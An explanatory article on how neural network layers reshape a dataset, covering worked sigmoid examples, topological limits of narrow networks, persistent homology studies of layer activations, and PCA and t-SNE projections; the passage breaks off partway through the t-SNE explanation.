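# Visualising how a neural network transforms a whole dataset, layer by layer

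## Three ways to look inside a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of simple steps. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes the brightness of every pixel in an image and returns ten scores, one for each digit. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers over many labelled examples until the scores are mostly right. Because nobody writes the rule that connects pixels to scores, the people who train the network have no explanation of how it works. Researchers have built many tools to provide one. One family of tools treats the dataset as a cloud of points and tracks how the network moves, stretches and squeezes the cloud between input and output.

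Each step in the chain is a layer, and a layer consists of units, often called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the total through a fixed curve. A common choice is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training changes the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards, but the activations differ from input to input. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* puts it this way: "Each example has a value for each unit".

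The layers between a network's input and output are called hidden layers. An input's representation at a layer is the list of activations that the layer produces for it. The essay *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015) uses the example of a small network that reads images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a list of 784 numbers, which a single hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units turns into a list of 100. Even this small network has 78,400 weights between its input and hidden layer, and a person would learn very little from reading them one by one.

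### One table per layer

Run all $N$ examples of a dataset through the network, write down what layer $l$ outputs for each, and the result is a table with $N$ rows and $d_l$ columns, where $d_l$ is the number of units in the layer. This is the notation, nearly enough, of Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks:

$$R^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(f^{(l-1)}(\cdots f^{(1)}(X)\cdots)\big) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times d_l}$$

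Here $X$ is the table of raw inputs and each $f$ is one layer. Row $i$ is the representation of example $i$, and column $j$ holds the activations of unit $j$ across the whole dataset. Some authors swap rows and columns. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does this for a layer of 2,048 units and about two million inputs. Each of the table's roughly four billion entries records only whether a unit is on or off for one input.

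Each row can be read as a set of coordinates. The table then describes $N$ points in a space with $d_l$ dimensions, and the next layer's table gives the same $N$ points new positions. *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, a draft textbook chapter by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, describes a layer as a geometric transformation of a distribution of data. The order of the columns doesn't matter, because shuffling the units doesn't change the distances or angles between the points.

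Analysts sometimes have to choose what counts as a row. An image network applies the same units to every patch of a picture, so one image produces a grid of activation lists. An analyst can flatten the grid into one long row or treat each patch as a separate row. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which maps the activations of an image classifier, uses one random patch from each of a million images.

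One can ask three different questions of the same trained network, and they use this table differently.

A whole-dataset view is a picture or measurement, computed from every example, of how the examples are positioned relative to one another at a given layer. For example, *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) studies how the shape of a two-class dataset changes as it passes through the layers.

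A per-example view shows what the network does with a single input, either by following it from layer to layer or by testing how the output responds to small changes in it. In *Looking at activations*, a lecture from a deep-learning course, Fleuret shows the activations for one handwritten character. Those of the early layers show clear edges, but those of the later layers are hard to interpret. Much of the work on image networks has been of this type, and *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) observes that it often explains predictions for single images or single neurons. *Activation Atlases* objects that this approach doesn't give an overview, just as inspecting trees one at a time doesn't produce a map of the forest.

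The decision boundary is the set of points in a space where the predicted class changes. Finding it in the input space means running the network on every possible input, including inputs that no dataset contains, so a decision-boundary view needs no rows of data. The statisticians Wickham, Cook and Hofmann call the general strategy displaying the model in the data space. For a classifier of points on a plane, it means colouring the plane by predicted class. Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, calls this the obvious way to visualise what a network does, but then turns to the hidden layer instead.

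### A dataset on a line

Olah's 2014 essay contains a dataset simple enough to work through by hand in all three views. Every input is a single number $x$. Class A fills the interval from $-1/3$ to $1/3$. Class B fills two intervals, from $-1$ to $-2/3$ and from $2/3$ to $1$, on either side of A.

A network with no hidden layer fails on this. It can only multiply $x$ by a weight and compare the result with a threshold, which cuts the line at a single point and so cannot separate the middle from both sides. If the points are spread evenly over the two classes, the best single cut gets 75% of them right and misclassifies one of B's two pieces. Booth (2026), in *Perceptrons*, course notes on the single-layer networks of the 1950s and 1960s, presents such limits as the motivation for adding layers.

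Two hidden units are enough. Take

$$h_1 = \sigma(20(x - 0.5)), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(20(-x - 0.5))$$

and let the network predict B whenever $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.5. The unit $h_1$ is close to 1 when $x$ is well above 0.5, and $h_2$ is close to 1 when $x$ is well below $-0.5$. (In Olah's version the units switch on above $-1/2$ and above $1/2$, and A is where only one of them is on. The mirrored pair makes the arithmetic easier.) These weights are hand-picked. Training would probably arrive at different ones.

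| $x$ | True class | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | B | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | B |
| −0.8 | B | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | B |
| −2/3 | B | 0.000 | 0.966 | 0.966 | B |
| −1/3 | A | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.034 | A |
| 0 | A | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | A |
| 1/3 | A | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.034 | A |
| 2/3 | B | 0.966 | 0.000 | 0.966 | B |
| 0.8 | B | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.998 | B |
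| 1 | B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | B |

A scatter plot of the two middle columns shows the whole dataset at once. All of class A clusters at the corner $(0, 0)$, the left piece of B sits near $(0, 1)$, and the right piece sits near $(1, 0)$. The straight line $h_1 + h_2 = 0.5$ separates A from both pieces of B by a wide margin, since the sum never goes above 0.035 for A or below 0.965 for B. The classes are now linearly separable, meaning that a flat surface (here a line) can divide them without error. They were not linearly separable at the input, and the output step needs this change because it can only make a flat cut. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course book, calls it the key insight about hidden layers that they supply new coordinates in which classes that no flat cut could divide become linearly separable.

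The plot also shows how the layer does this. Nearly all its stretching happens where there are no data. The layer shrinks the right piece of B from $1/3$ of a unit to 0.034, and it stretches the empty gap between $1/3$ and $2/3$, which starts at the same length, to 0.93.

No examples fall in the gap, so a plot of the data alone doesn't show what the network does there, and many output rules fit the points perfectly well. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 would both separate the classes, but the lower one moves the right-hand switch from A to B to about $x = 0.39$, and the higher one moves it to about $x = 0.61$.

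The prediction switches where $h_1 + h_2 = 0.5$. Near $x = 0.5$, $h_2$ is negligible (about two billionths), and $h_1$ equals one half exactly when $20(x - 0.5) = 0$. One boundary is therefore at $x = 0.5$ and, by symmetry, the other is at $x = -0.5$. The network predicts A between these boundaries and B outside them. This rule applies to every number on the line, so 0.45 gets A, 0.55 gets B, and 40 also gets B, even though it is nothing like anything in the dataset.

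But we can learn nothing about the hidden layer from those two numbers. If the factor 20 in both units is replaced by 200, the boundary stays practically where it was, but the representation changes. At $x = 1/3$ the activation of $h_1$ falls from 0.034 to about $3 \times 10^{-15}$, and each group of examples collapses almost to a point. Larger networks have the same persistent problem, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations. The boundary also doesn't show where the data lie. It would look the same if thousands of examples were close to $x = 0.5$ as it does here, where none are closer than a sixth of a unit.

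For the per-example view, pick $x = 0.8$. Its representation is $h_1 = 0.9975$ and $h_2$ practically zero, the sum clears 0.5 easily, and the prediction is B. One can therefore report that this example is a B because of $h_1$, with $h_2$ playing no part. A second thing to compute is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes:

$$\frac{d}{dx}(h_1 + h_2) = 20\,h_1(1-h_1) - 20\,h_2(1-h_2)$$

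This is about 0.05 at $x = 0.8$ and 5 at the boundary, $x = 0.5$. Moving the input by 0.01 therefore shifts the sum by about 0.0005 at $x = 0.8$ and 0.05 at the boundary.

Both facts about $x = 0.8$ are correct, but both can mislead. Judging the input's importance by its gradient would suggest that $x$ hardly matters to this prediction, even though it is the network's only input. Moving $x$ by 0.3 is enough to change the prediction, because the sigmoid is flat at 0.8 and steep at 0.5, but extending the slope at 0.8 in a straight line gives an estimate of about 10. (Methods that use gradients to explain single predictions have ways of dealing with such flat regions.) The trace of $x = 0.8$ also doesn't show that B has another piece on the far side of A, or that a whole unit exists to handle that piece. Tracing $x = -0.8$ as well would show this, but one would have to know to try it.

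### Layers too wide to draw

The scatter plot worked because the hidden layer had two units, one for each axis. Three units would still be manageable, but the output layer of a digit classifier has ten. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) points out that one could plot two units at a time, but that the number of charts grows with the square of the number of units. Ten units make 45 pairs, and a layer of 512, about the size *Activation Atlases* deals with, makes 130,816. None of these charts shows how the points are arranged in the full space.

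Flattening a layer's entire output into a single row produces many more dimensions, which makes the data much harder to visualise. Fleuret gives figures for two well-known image classifiers. In LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, an MNIST digit goes from 784 dimensions at the input to as many as 18,000 inside the network. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network from 2015, a photograph goes from 150,000 to as many as 800,000. Decision boundaries have the same problem, since the boundary of an MNIST classifier is generally a 783-dimensional surface.

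A projection places high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions, where they can be drawn, and preserves their original arrangement as well as possible. The resulting picture depends on which aspects of the arrangement the method preserves. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while t-SNE tries to keep each point close to its original neighbours.

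Even the two-unit example shows how much the choice of projection matters. Suppose the hidden layer's two dimensions had to be reduced to one. Plotting $h_1 + h_2$ for every example keeps A and B separate, while plotting $h_1$ alone puts the left piece of B on top of A. If the two classes have equal numbers of examples, spread evenly, the data vary twice as much along $h_1 - h_2$ as along $h_1 + h_2$. PCA therefore projects the data onto $h_1 - h_2$, which lays them out as B, then A, then B, the same order as at the input. A reader of that plot would wrongly conclude that the layer had done nothing to make the classes linearly separable.

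## What a layer can do to the shape of a dataset

In the one-dimensional example, two hidden units bent a line so that one flat cut could separate its classes. Whether a layer can do this for a given dataset depends largely on how many units it has and on the activation function each unit applies to its total. Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* works this out for very narrow networks, where one can see the whole transformation.

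### One layer as a continuous movement

Olah's standard case is a layer that uses tanh, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid but running from −1 to 1. The layer computes $\tanh(Wx+b)$, where the matrix $W$ holds the weights and the vector $b$ holds the biases. This takes three steps, and each of them can run gradually as $t$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$x \mapsto p(t)\,x, \qquad x \mapsto x + t\,b, \qquad x \mapsto (1-t)\,x + t\tanh(x)$$

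The path $p(t)$ starts at the identity matrix, which moves nothing, and ends at $W$. The points therefore rotate, stretch or shear together, then all shift by $b$, and then tanh squeezes each coordinate separately into the range between −1 and 1. Shown in sequence, these steps form an animation of the layer. For a layer with two inputs and two units, the first and last frames are exact because the points don't need to be projected.

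The network only computes the end result, so the animator chooses the frames in between, and a bad choice can mislead. Suppose $W$ rotates the plane by 180 degrees. Blending gradually from the identity to $W$ would move each point in a straight line to its opposite, and the whole dataset would collapse to a single point halfway through. Rotating the plane gradually avoids this. Olah's general solution uses the determinant of $W$, the factor by which $W$ scales areas (or volumes), which is zero if $W$ flattens the space and negative if $W$ mirrors it. The identity can be changed continuously into any matrix with a positive determinant without flattening the space along the way. If the determinant is negative, swapping two hidden units makes it positive.

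One of Olah's animations follows two slightly entangled spirals through four hidden layers, and by the end they are linearly separable. Another network fails to separate two spirals that wind more tightly. The spirals in both pairs are open curves, so a continuous movement could in principle pull each pair apart. The failure must come from the amount of bending required or from the training.

### Layers that cannot tear or merge

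The theorem behind the films is that a tanh layer with as many units as inputs is a homeomorphism if $W$ is invertible. A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It can bend and stretch a shape by any amount, but it can't tear the shape or glue parts of it together.

The proof takes the layer's steps one at a time. If $W$ is invertible, multiplying by $W^{-1}$ undoes the multiplication by $W$, and both operations are continuous. Subtracting $b$ undoes the shift. The function tanh always increases, so it never maps two different numbers to the same value, and its inverse is continuous on the interval from −1 to 1. Because tanh only takes values inside that interval, the theorem treats the layer as a map onto an open box and not onto the whole space. A composition of homeomorphisms is a homeomorphism, so the result holds for any number of such layers.

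It follows that a connected set stays connected, a loop stays a loop, and a region that another one encloses stays enclosed.

### The disc and the ring

Olah uses this to find a dataset that some networks can never classify. Class A is a disc of radius $1/3$ in the plane, and class B is a ring around it with inner radius $2/3$ and outer radius 1. Olah claims that no network whose layers have at most two units can separate the classes, no matter how many layers it has.

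If every layer is a homeomorphism, B still surrounds A in the last hidden layer. If a line has all of A on one side, a straight path from a point of A directly away from the line must cross B on that same side, so the line doesn't separate A from B. Otherwise, some layer has a $W$ with determinant zero, which collapses the plane onto a line or a point. Moving from any point of A along a direction that $W$ flattens also leads to B, so a point of A and a point of B end up in the same place, and no later layer can separate them.

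The network that Olah trained on this dataset, with one hidden layer of two units, never found a solution but still reached 80% accuracy. That is consistent with the theorem, which only excludes a perfect score. We can build a network that scores well without separating the classes by applying the two units of the one-dimensional example to the horizontal coordinate, making them steeper, and moving their switching points to just outside $\pm 1/3$. This network predicts A in a vertical strip that contains the whole disc and about 26% of the ring, so it gets 87% right if the two classes have equal numbers of points. The essay doesn't give the balance of the classes, which matters for interpreting the 80%. The ring has five times the area of the disc, so if the points covered both evenly, a network that always answered B would score 83%.

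Two steep units draw two lines on the plane, and two lines can't enclose anything. Three can. Let $u_1, u_2, u_3$ be arrows of length 1 that point in directions 120° apart, and take

$$h_i = \sigma\big(20\,(u_i \cdot x - 0.35)\big), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3$$

Each unit switches on beyond one side of a triangle that just contains the disc. The sum $h_1+h_2+h_3$ stays below 0.42 on the whole disc and above 0.83 on the whole ring, so a flat cut at 0.6 separates the classes without error. These weights are again hand-picked, whereas Olah's network learned its weights in training. In the space of the three units, the plane has become a curved sheet with the disc at its tip. On the sheet, the disc is still a disc and the ring still goes around it, but the third unit added a direction in which to bend them, so the flat cut can now slice off the tip.

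### How far the argument reaches

The proof applies to the complete disc and ring, while a dataset is a finite sample of points with gaps between them. For any two arrangements of a finite set of points in the plane, some homeomorphism carries one to the other, so topology never rules out classifying the training data perfectly. A deep network with two units per layer could in principle pull all the disc's points out through a gap in the ring. It would then misclassify new points that fall in the gap, though this might rarely happen if the gap is narrow enough.

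Olah calls a version of this trick the easy way out. A network can leave two shapes tangled and stretch the place where they are caught until it is so thin that it contains hardly any data. This produces very steep slopes and near-jumps in the layer's output, and Olah suggests penalising steep slopes during training. He suspects that this kind of cheating leads to a dead end, but admits that someone who only wants accurate predictions might not care. The disc-and-ring obstruction therefore concerns perfect separation, and we can't infer a network's accuracy from it.

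The homeomorphism proof also fails for a widely used activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It outputs $\max(0,z)$, which sends every negative number to zero, so the original values can't be recovered. A layer that merges points might be able to do what a homeomorphism can't. Naitzat and colleagues give the example of the map $(x,y) \mapsto (|x|,|y|)$, which folds the plane twice. After this fold, a straight line can separate the two classes in Olah's dataset, because the two coordinates of a disc point add up to at most $\sqrt{2}/3 \approx 0.47$, and those of a ring point to at least 0.67. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since $|x| = \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$, so the fold needs four units.

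Several theorems show that no network with two ReLU units per layer can separate the disc from the ring. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region (the set of inputs that get one class) stretches to infinity. This holds for ReLU and for any continuous, strictly increasing or decreasing activation function. A region that contains the disc must therefore cross the ring, so the network misclassifies part of B.

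The proof for ReLU has two cases. If all units stay active throughout a piece of the region, the hidden layers act on that piece as an invertible linear map with a shift, and the argument for reversible layers applies. Otherwise, some unit is off at some point and loses information, because making its input more negative doesn't change its output. The class therefore stays the same along a half-line. Traced back to the input, this half-line leads out of any box drawn around the data.

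*Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) reaches the same obstruction through level sets. A level set is the set of inputs at which a function takes one fixed value. For a function that is positive on the disc and negative on the ring, the level set at zero contains a bounded piece between the two. Johnson proves that a network with two or more inputs that is no wider than its input can't even approximate a function with a bounded piece in a level set. The theorem covers every uniformly continuous activation function that one-to-one functions can approximate. ReLU qualifies because tilting its flat half slightly makes it one-to-one. The absolute value doesn't qualify, so the theorem doesn't rule out the napkin fold.

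Hanin and Sellke (2017), as quoted by Beise and colleagues, showed that the minimum width that lets ReLU networks approximate every continuous function on a box is between $d_{in}+1$ and $d_{in}+d_{out}$, where $d_{in}$ and $d_{out}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For two inputs and one output, both bounds equal three, the width at which Olah's problem became easy. Grigsby and Lindsey later proved the result on unbounded regions another way, in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020), by studying how the flat pieces of a ReLU network fit together.

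All this depends on how the layers are connected. In a residual network each block adds its output to its own input, so the original coordinates can bypass a narrow layer. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) shows that a residual network needs only one unit in each hidden layer to be a universal approximator, whereas the region where a plain ReLU network no wider than its input has positive output must have either zero or infinite volume.

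It isn't clear how often real data cause this problem. Olah doubts that images of cats completely surround images of dogs, though he thinks subtler tangles are plausible. He also cites a result that any $n$-dimensional manifold (a smooth shape with $n$ independent directions) can be untangled in $2n+2$ dimensions. If the classes are low-dimensional manifolds in a high-dimensional space, as many researchers suspect, a layer with hundreds of units probably has enough dimensions to untangle them. In that case, the theorems explain why very narrow networks fail, but we have to measure what training does to the shapes in wide ones.

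### Counting pieces, loops and voids

The Betti numbers of a shape are the numbers of separate pieces ($\beta_0$), loops ($\beta_1$) and enclosed voids ($\beta_2$) it has. A disc has $(\beta_0, \beta_1) = (1, 0)$ and a ring has $(1, 1)$. A hollow sphere has $(\beta_0, \beta_1, \beta_2) = (1, 0, 1)$, and the surface of a doughnut has $(1, 2, 1)$, because one loop runs around the hole and another around the tube. Homeomorphisms leave Betti numbers unchanged.

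The Betti numbers of a finite dataset are uninformative, because $N$ points are just $N$ separate pieces. To recover the shape the points came from, we can join those that are close together, but this requires choosing a distance that counts as close. Persistent homology is a way to track features across all distances and identify those that last over a wide range.

We place twelve points like the hours on a clock face of radius 1. We join two points with an edge whenever their distance is at most $\varepsilon$, fill in a triangle whenever all three of its edges are present, and do the same for larger groups of points.

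| Distance $\varepsilon$ | What happens | Pieces $\beta_0$ | Loops $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.52 | no point reaches its neighbour | 12 | 0 |
| 0.52 | neighbouring hours join up into a circle | 1 | 1 |
| 1.73 | 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form a filled triangle across the middle | 1 | 0 |

The loop appears at 0.52 and disappears at 1.73. Analysts draw this lifetime as a bar in a chart called a barcode, and treat long bars as real features and short bars as accidents of sampling. Four points at the corners of a square inscribed in the same clock face would give a loop lasting only from 1.41 to 2, which is much weaker evidence of a circle.

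The Betti numbers of each class don't describe where the classes are relative to each other. A disc next to a ring has the same Betti numbers as a disc inside the ring, but only the first arrangement is linearly separable. In the one-dimensional example, B was in two pieces both before and after the hidden layer, yet the classes became separable. A classifier therefore doesn't have to simplify the topology of its classes. Whether trained networks do so anyway is an empirical question.

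### Ten layers and nine discs

Naitzat and colleagues tested this in more than 10,000 experiments. They built three datasets whose topology they knew in advance:

- D-I lies in the plane. Class A consists of nine discs, and class B is a large disc with nine holes, one around each of them.
- D-II consists of nine pairs of linked solid rings in three dimensions, one ring of each pair in each class.
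- D-III consists of nine nests in three dimensions, each with a spherical shell of A trapped between an outer shell and an inner ball of B.

Class A therefore has Betti numbers $(9,0)$ in D-I, $(9,9,0)$ in D-II and $(9,0,9)$ in D-III. Most of the networks had 15 units in each hidden layer, though some were narrower and others had up to 50. All had four to ten layers. The activation function was tanh, ReLU or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. For each combination of dataset, architecture and activation function, at least 30 networks were trained until they made no errors on the training data and had an error rate of about 0.01% on new data.

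Each layer stretches some regions and shrinks others, so distances in different layers aren't directly comparable. Naitzat and colleagues therefore connected each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the number of steps along these connections. They chose $k$ and the cut-off so that the input gave the correct Betti numbers. This gave 14 neighbours for D-I, 35 for the other two and a cut-off of 2.5 steps, and they used the same values for every layer. A single computation took tens of seconds for a layer of five units and about half an hour for a layer of 50.

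The counts fell from layer to layer in all three datasets, nearly always to the minimum of one piece and no holes. One pictured example is a ReLU network with three units per layer that separates five discs from the square around them. From layer 2 to layer 8, the number of pieces in the class of discs went 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1. On all datasets the counts fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, where they sometimes rose for a layer or two. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest.

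In networks with fewer layers, the early layers did about as little as before, and most of the reduction happened in the last few. Naitzat and colleagues conclude that shallow networks mainly change geometry until close to the output, while deep ones spread the change in topology more evenly. They also propose that faster simplification explains why ReLU networks tend to perform better than tanh networks. The experiments on the artificial datasets don't support this explanation very well, because they only include networks that had reached near-perfect accuracy, whichever activation function they used.

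For real data they used handwritten digits from MNIST and three smaller collections of measurements of pulsars, banknotes and electric motors. For MNIST, they reduced each image to its 50 leading principal components and trained networks to tell zeros from all other digits. These networks had ten layers, with ten units in each hidden layer. The following table gives $\beta_0+\beta_1+\beta_2$ for the zeros at three cut-offs.

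| Activation | Cut-off | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 266 | 156 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 108 | 10 | 1 |
| leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| leaky ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

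The simplification looks dramatic at the smallest cut-off, but at the largest the zeros form a single piece without holes from the start, so there is nothing to simplify. Nobody knows the true topology of the set of all handwritten zeros, so nobody can say which row is right, and many of the 525 features are probably accidents of sampling. The smaller collections gave similar results. For genuine banknotes, for example, the number of pieces fell to one with ReLU but stopped at two with tanh. Naitzat and colleagues considered a direct analysis of large image collections such as ImageNet largely out of reach at the time.

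### Topology or distance

These results are in tension with Olah's theorem. A tanh layer with 15 inputs and 15 units is a homeomorphism unless its weight matrix is singular, so it can't change Betti numbers, yet the measured numbers fall. Naitzat and colleagues attribute this to rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so tanh of a large number becomes exactly 1, which merges points that should stay distinct.

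Rounding doesn't explain the result with leaky ReLU, which never levels off and is reversible, though it may well contribute with tanh. In the MNIST test with leaky ReLU and a cut-off of 1.5, the count falls from 340 at layer 1 to 1 at layer 8. All these layers have ten units, so unless some weight matrix was singular, each layer was a homeomorphism and the true Betti numbers didn't change. The distances must have changed instead, since two pieces that move close enough together count as one at a fixed cut-off, even if they never touch.

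*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) makes this objection precise for ReLU networks with a method that needs no distances. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided cells and applies one linear map with a shift in each cell. Topology can change only if the network flattens a cell or sends points from different cells to the same place. Beshkov's algorithm uses linear programming to search exactly for input points that land in the same place, glues those points together, and counts the holes in the result.

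In a small test, Beshkov trained networks to draw curves in the plane. In one case, the ends of an open curve nearly met. Ordinary persistent homology found a loop, while the new method correctly found none.

Beshkov then repeated the experiments on D-I, D-II and D-III with 7,500 to 8,000 points each. The usual method reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers, but the distance-free method showed a much slower decline on all three datasets. Beshkov concludes that the earlier counts probably described geometry more than topology, and that real changes in topology happen gradually.

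This is probably the best evidence so far, but the method makes errors. It only examines cells that contain data, so it misses any gluing that involves an empty cell. It can also wrongly report a gluing when one of the points lies inside an occupied cell but outside the shape the data came from. The supporting theorem assumes that the part of the shape inside each cell is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, and the method needs too much computation for large networks. The comparison therefore covers only artificial data.

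The older counts can still be useful even if we accept Beshkov's correction. An output layer makes a flat cut, and how well that cut works depends on where the points are, not on whether two clusters touch. A falling count at a fixed cut-off shows that the points of a class are gathering, but it isn't evidence that the network has torn or glued anything.

In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in predictive coding networks. The layers of these networks repeatedly adjust their activations to reduce the mismatch between neighbouring layers, rather than computing an answer in a single pass. The same process can run backwards to reconstruct an input from a class label. Preserving structure that an ordinary classifier can throw away would help with that reconstruction.

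They trained 30 networks of each design, with eight hidden layers, on D-I and on MNIST. To measure when simplification happens, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer $\ell$ by the drop $\Delta(\ell)$ in the Betti count that occurs there:

$$\mathrm{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta(\ell)}{\sum_\ell \Delta(\ell)}$$

If nine discs merge into one, with four mergers at layer 2 and four at layer 6, the COM is 4. On D-I, the predictive coding networks simplified the data 3.6 layers later on average than ordinary networks with the same widths and activation function. Smaller networks simplified the data earlier than larger ones, and designs that simplified it earlier tended to produce worse reconstructions (the rank correlation between COM and reconstruction error was −0.58). This fits the idea that merging pieces destroys information, though a correlation across designs doesn't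 prove it.

The MNIST part again followed only the zeros. Shaw and colleagues computed counts for cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 on a normalised distance scale, but focused on 0.2 and 0.3 because smaller values left the points fragmented in most layers and larger ones joined everything almost at once. At those two cut-offs, the number of pieces fell with depth. Their measure also ignores any later rise in the count, and it depends on distances, so Beshkov's objection applies here too.

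*Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this claim. It argues that if a well-trained network turns each familiar class into one piece without holes, a group of inputs that still has a complicated shape at the output must be unfamiliar. The paper notes that the original evidence for the claim came from simulations and low-dimensional versions of MNIST. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it may not matter whether the simplification is topological or geometric, as long as familiar and unfamiliar data reliably differ.

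### Following a feature through the layers

Betti numbers have another weakness, which better distances wouldn't fix. If a class has two loops in one layer and two in the next, the counts don't show whether they are the same loops. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) provides a way to track features between layers. It builds a network of joined points for each layer, as in the clock-face example, and uses the movement of the data from one layer to the next to connect these networks in a chain. Paluzo-Hidalgo can then measure how long a feature lasts as the cut-off grows within a layer (layer persistence) or how long it lasts from layer to layer (MLP persistence, where MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the plain type of neural network discussed so far).

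In practice the chain works backwards from the output. Two points count as joined in a layer only if they are close there, are also joined in the next layer, and belong to the same cluster at the output. Each connected group of points has a trajectory, the list of groups it belongs to from input to output. Groups can merge but never split, so a drawing of all the trajectories looks like streams running together.

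The worked example, which is close to Olah's, is a network with three sigmoid hidden units and one output, trained to 100% accuracy on two concentric circles. According to the linked analysis, one of the input's two loops persists in the hidden layer, the other disappears, and a new one appears. The lifetimes alone suggest that both circles survived, because the hidden layer also has two loops. These last from 0.18 to 0.43 and from 0.20 to 0.42, compared with 0.12 to 0.72 and 0.17 to 0.45 in the input.

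Olah's reasoning casts doubt on this. A layer from two inputs to three sigmoid units merges no points unless its weights collapse the plane to a line or a point. If they did, points from the two circles would coincide and the network couldn't have reached 100% accuracy. Both circles must therefore still exist in the hidden layer, and the disappearance almost certainly comes from the chosen cut-offs (0.5 for the input, 0.4 for the hidden layer and 0.2 for the output).

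The trajectories are easier to trust. Of the 300 points, 150 form one group that stays together throughout and 147 form another. The remaining three start as two separate groups and join the group of 147 at the output. Every group contains only one class, which is not very surprising because the method never joins points from different output clusters and the network classifies every point correctly.

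Paluzo-Hidalgo also applied the method to 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions, each described by 21 numbers. The task was to tell normal patterns from worrying ones. In a network with hidden layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 units, all changes in the trajectories happened within the first three layers. Paluzo-Hidalgo took this as a sign that the network was larger than necessary and trained a new one with a single hidden layer of 32 units, which reached an accuracy of 0.96. The paper doesn't report the larger network's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the smaller one is less accurate.

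## Snapshots of hidden layers projected to two dimensions

A scatter plot of a layer's activations can show patterns that nobody thought to look for, whereas counting the layer's pieces and loops requires deciding in advance what to count. For a wide layer, analysts usually make the plot by projecting the activations onto a plane.

In the standard procedure, the analyst chooses a set of examples, often a few thousand that the network didn't see during training. The analyst then builds a table of one layer's activations for these examples and projects its rows to two dimensions. Finally, the analyst colours each point by its true class and looks up the inputs behind any points that seem interesting. The usual projection methods don't use the class labels, so if the colours form separate groups, the activations must contain some information about the classes.

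### PCA

PCA is the oldest of the common methods and the easiest to interpret. It subtracts each column's average from the table and computes the covariance matrix, which describes how the units vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in the layer's space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions with the two largest eigenvalues, the plot places an example with centred activations $r_i$ at the point $(r_i \cdot v_1,\; r_i \cdot v_2)$.

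No linear projection keeps more of the variance than principal component analysis (PCA) or allows a more accurate reconstruction of the original points, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of projection methods. The earliest PCA plot they could identify dates from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

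The share of the variance that the plot displays is the sum of the two largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. A plot can display a high share and still mislead, as PCA's plot of the two-unit network did in the first section.

Olah's essay *Visualizing MNIST* (2014) applies PCA to the raw pixels of handwritten digits. The first principal component separates ones from zeros, but most of the other digits overlap. Olah concludes that linear projections are too simple for this dataset. Reproducing all the distances between images doesn't work very well either. In one of the essay's examples, two very different digits are less than three times as far apart as two similar ones (12.0 versus 4.53). Methods that focus on each point's nearest neighbours do better.

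### t-SNE

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the most popular of these methods. t-SNE describes neighbourhoods in the original space with one set of probabilities and neighbourhoods in the plane with another, then moves the points in the plane until the two sets match as closely as possible.

Suppose that point $x_i$ picks another point at random as its neighbour, and that the chance of picking a point falls with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of width $\sigma_i$. The probability of picking $x_j$ is

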